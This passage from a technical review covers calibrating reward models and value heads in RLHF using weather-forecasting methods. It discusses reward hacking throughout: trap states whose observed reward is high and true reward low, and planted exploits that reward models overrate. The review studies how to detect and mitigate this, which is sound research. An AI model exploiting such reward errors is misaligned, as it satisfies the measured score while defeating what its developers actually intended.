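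Their analysis also shows how much shared errors reduce the benefit of combining experts. In a simplified model with two possible answers, suppose each expert alone is right 84 per cent of the time. By their formula, four experts with independent scores would together be right 98 per cent of the time. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, four experts would be right 90 per cent of the time, and adding more could not raise accuracy above 92 per cent.

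SLOP selects among finished answers and does not train a policy. In principle, the weighted score could serve as a reward, since the method approximates the optimum of training with a KL penalty. But the 200 questions only cover answers that the generator already produces, and a policy trained on the score could start producing answers they don't cover.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the value of an action when either the agent's value estimates or its human annotators disagree:

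adjusted value = μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)]

Here μ is the average of several Q-functions, σₘ is their standard deviation, and σₕ is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the discount.

The main experiments use small grid worlds in which some squares are traps, with a high observed reward and a low true one. An ordinary agent visited the traps 16.2 times in the final evaluation. Measuring disagreement among the Q-functions and among the annotators, without acting on it, only reduced this to 13.5. Discounting by Q-function disagreement alone gave 4 visits, discounting by annotator disagreement alone gave 9, and using both gave close to zero. Singha attributes the 4 visits that remained with Q-function disagreement alone to "spurious agreement", in which the Q-functions converge on the same wrong value.

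However, the annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to give erratic ratings at the traps, so the disagreement marked the traps by design. Real annotators might all miss the same fault, for example when an answer is confident but wrong. The paper also reports inconsistent counts of the method's trap visits over the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, with 10 in one table and 274 in another. The experiments support using uncertainty in the objective when it points to the errors, but they offer little evidence about how often it would.

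The formula also depends on where zero lies. If μ is −2 and the denominator is 2, the adjusted value is −1, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so a developer would need to shift them to a meaningful origin before applying this discount. A mean shift normally leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but with this discount it can change it.

### Distributional rewards and value heads

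*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) comes closest to distributional regression followed by policy training. Dorka trained output layers on a frozen eight-billion-parameter language model to predict quantiles of human ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a second network to weight the attributes for each prompt. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, slightly above ArmoRM's 90.8.

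Dorka then trained a policy on the average of −e^(−λr) over the predicted distribution, which penalises responses that might get very low ratings. The policy produced fewer extremely bad responses than one trained on a single-number reward. However, the reward model learns the quantiles during its original training, so they are not a later correction. The distribution also mainly represents disagreement between raters rather than the model's own uncertainty.

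For a normal distribution, this objective ranks answers by mean − λ × variance/2. In the EMOS example, the exploit has both a higher mean and a lower variance, so it would rank higher however risk-averse the developer was.

In *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025), the value head has several output layers that each predict quantiles of the return, and the algorithm averages these quantiles across the layers. It then computes an advantage for each quantile and takes the mean. Since every step is linear, the result equals the ordinary advantage computed from the mean prediction. The predicted distribution can therefore affect the policy only by changing how the value head learns. *DFPO* (2026) extends advantage estimation to distributions with a similar recursion.

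With a noisy learned reward for dialogue, *DVPO* reached 86.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.2 for PPO and 86.3 before training. After training on science questions, it averaged 39.6 per cent over science and math tests, compared with 37.3 for PPO. The loss is designed to narrow the lower end of the predicted distribution and widen the upper end, so these gains are not evidence for calibration. The value head also learns throughout the run rather than receiving a correction beforehand.

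### Recalibrating predictions for unfinished answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution as well as the finished answer. If its score represents the probability that the solution will end correctly, it does much the same job as a value head. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that leading process reward models often overestimated the probability of success, especially for weaker language models and harder problems.

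One study sampled solutions to 500 math problems and cut them off after each step. It had the language model finish each partial solution several times and recorded the share of completions that were correct. It then replaced the process reward model's output layer with one that predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of that success rate.

| Language model and test | ECE before | ECE after |
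|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Always predicting almost zero would produce a figure about as low as the one in the third row, because the model in that row solves only 0.4 per cent of AIME problems.

Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning helped with weaker models that were overrated nearly everywhere, but typically failed on AIME. These methods use only the score, whereas the new output layer also uses the network's internal representation of the problem and the solution so far. It can therefore correct the same score differently for different problems, which goes beyond recalibration in the narrow sense. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaces the separate percentiles with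 a single function whose quantiles cannot cross. This function improved calibration further when the process reward model already ranked solutions reliably.

Neither paper trains a policy. They use the predictions to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99 per cent chance of at least one success is

n = log(0.01) / log(1 − p), rounded up

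This gives 2 attempts when p is 0.9 and 44 when it is 0.1, so overconfidence leads to too few attempts. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a fixed 64 attempts gave 64.4 per cent accuracy. Using the uncorrected predictions reduced this to about one attempt and 46.7 per cent accuracy. The corrected predictions reached 62.2 per cent with 36 per cent of the fixed 64 attempts. Calibration matters here because the number of attempts depends on the probability itself, not just on the ranking.

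Park and colleagues point out that a partial solution's chance of success depends on which language model continues it, and that a process reward model does not receive this information. A correction fitted to one policy may therefore be wrong for another, including a later version of the same policy.

### Bellman calibration

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most direct theory for recalibrating a value estimate after training. They consider an agent that collects rewards over many steps, so that a log may contain single steps but no complete returns. A value function v is Bellman calibrated if

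v(S) = E[R + γv(S′) | v(S)]

where S is the current state, R the next reward, S′ the next state, and the average assumes that the agent follows a given target policy. Among all states with a predicted value of 5, for example, the next reward plus the discounted next prediction must average 5.

The correction is a one-dimensional map from old predictions to new ones. Each round of fitting computes the target R + γv(S′) for the logged steps, using the latest corrected values, and regresses it on the original prediction. The regression can be a histogram, which averages the targets in each bin, or an isotonic fit. van der Laan and Kallus recommend a hybrid that uses isotonic regression once to find the bins and then keeps them fixed. If another policy produced the log, they also adjust the targets for the difference between the two policies.

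A small example shows why the fit needs several rounds. Suppose a value head predicts either 0.8 or 0.2, with no discounting. From states rated 0.8, half of all attempts end at once with a reward of 1, and the rest move to a state rated 0.2. From those states, 10 per cent of attempts end with a reward of 1, and the rest end with a reward of 0. The first round corrects 0.2 to 0.1, but it still uses the old 0.2 when it corrects 0.8, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The second round uses the corrected 0.1 and gives the true value, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

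Their main bound separates what such a map can and cannot repair:

value error ≤ [√C / (1 − γ)] × (calibration error + refinement error)

Calibration error is the remaining mismatch in the definition above. Refinement error is the error of the best possible map from the original predictions, so it measures the information those predictions lack. C is a coverage factor, which equals 1 when the policy leaves the distribution of states unchanged. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier is at least 100, so the bound can be very loose. The bound does not apply when γ is 1, the usual setting for language models. In that setting, each answer soon ends, so a developer can regress the complete return on the prediction instead.

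In synthetic tests where the original fit had stopped too early, all the maps reduced the squared value error by about 20 per cent. In a test on logged data from a simulated hopping robot, the hybrid cut the calibration error of a well-trained Q-function by 21 to 23 per cent across eleven target policies, but the squared error of its one-step predictions did not improve.

The theory and the experiments both assume a fixed target policy, and nobody used the corrected values to update a policy. In PPO, the first update already changes the returns that the value head has to predict. A map fitted beforehand could still make that first update safer. When a value head is copied from a reward model, its predictions start far too low and rise along the answer. Position in the text barely predicts the final return, so the fitted map would probably be almost flat. The corrected predictions would all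 be close to the average return, much like the starting point that prevented collapse in the phone-agent experiment.

### Where the weather analogy fails

A correction fitted before training would need labels for the high-scoring outputs that training makes common, and a way to detect errors that all the estimates share. It would also need to stay accurate as the policy changes in response to it. The table compares the methods on these points.

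| Method | Labels it uses | Errors shared by all members | Tested during policy training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS or BMA on reward scores | True reward of sampled outputs | Missed unless the labels and predictors reveal them | No |
| Cautious ensemble score | None beyond the reward models' training data | Missed | Yes, with PPO |
| Uncertainty discount | Several ratings per action | Found only if annotators disagree | Yes, mainly in grid worlds |
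| SLOP | Correct answers to 200 questions | Found if common in the sample | No, selection only |
| Recalibrated process rewards | Repeated completions and a checker | Found on the kinds of problem sampled | No, sampling budgets only |
| Bellman calibration | Logged steps and their rewards | Missed if the measured reward is wrong | No, fixed policy |

Weather services get an observation for every forecast, but a developer may have only 200 labels for a reward model, of which about two fall in the top 1 per cent of scores. A regression fitted to these labels can still look precise at high scores. If the labels scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the prediction for a score three standard deviations above average is only about 0.11. That figure assumes the relationship between score and true reward is linear. If true reward levels off or falls among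 the highest scores, the forecast will be wrong there despite its small standard error, and those are the scores that training pushes towards.

Uncertainty estimates can help developers choose which comparisons people should label. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) fits a normal distribution around the roughly 512 parameters of a trained reward model's output layer, then selects the comparisons with the highest uncertainty for labeling. This method is closely related to Bayesian averaging and requires no change to the original training. But it will miss wrong scores that have low estimated uncertainty, so developers would also need samples from a trial policy.

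The main difference from forecasting is that training moves the policy towards whatever errors a correction leaves. Good average performance on held-out answers from the starting policy is therefore weak evidence of how well the correction will work on answers the policy produces later in training.

Value heads fit the analogy better in one respect, because every sampled answer supplies a return to compare with the prediction, without extra labelling. But even a perfectly corrected value head would not fix a reward that favours the wrong answers.

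### Reforecasts and sliding windows for a changing policy

After retraining a reward model, developers can easily produce the equivalent of a weather reforecast. They can rescore every output they have labelled and fit a new correction immediately, because changing the reward model does not change an answer's true quality.

This approach is harder to apply when the policy changes. Old labels remain valid for the old answers, but the new policy may rarely write such answers. For a value head, even the old returns go out of date, because they reflect how an earlier policy would have finished the text. The equivalent of a reforecast would be to have the current policy complete partial answers, as Park and colleagues did with a fixed model. This is practical when a program checks the results, but much less so when people have to check them.

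A sliding window would use only the most recent outputs. With two labels per training step, a 40-label window would cover the last 20 steps. Vannitsem and colleagues note that corrections fitted on sliding windows often get worse for a while after a change to the weather model. In reinforcement learning, every update changes the policy, so the window would always lag behind the current policy.

The best window of past data for fitting the correction probably differs between reward and value estimates. A frozen reward model gives the same score to the same answer throughout training, so it makes sense to keep old labels and add new ones. Pooling labels from all rounds also worked best in the iterated RLHF experiments. A value head needs a short window, and training produces enough returns to fill one. In weather forecasting, several years of data usually beat 40 days, but that result holds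 when the errors stay mostly the same, which they may not do when the policy changes rapidly.

### An experiment on rewards and one on values

A useful test of EMOS would include two planted exploits, one that every reward model overrates and one that only some do. All the runs would start from the same policy and use a fixed budget of labels from an exact checker or a much stronger judge. They would use an algorithm that preserves the scale of the rewards, and the researchers would tune β separately for each of these rewards:

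- the raw average score
- the average minus an unfitted disagreement penalty
- the EMOS mean
- the EMOS 10 per cent quantile, fitted once
- the same quantile, refitted on new outputs during training
- the average score of reward models retrained on the same labels

The EMOS mean should match the raw average after tuning, so comparing the two would check the set-up. Comparing the fitted quantile with the unfitted penalty would show whether calibrating the spread is worth the labels. The quantile could plausibly win on the exploit where the reward models disagree but fail on the one where they agree. Retraining is an essential control, because the labels might do more good in training the reward models to detect the exploit than in adjusting only four coefficients.

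An experiment on value heads could start PPO on long answers, with λ at 0.95, from four versions of the same copied value head: uncorrected, passed through a one-dimensional map, replaced by a constant equal to the average return, and fully pretrained. If the map did no better than the constant, its benefit would come from setting the right level. If full pretraining beat both, the additional gain would come from better discrimination. Running all four versions once with an exact checker and once with an exploitable reward model would also test whether a wrong value head contributes to reward hacking, which existing experiments have not settled.
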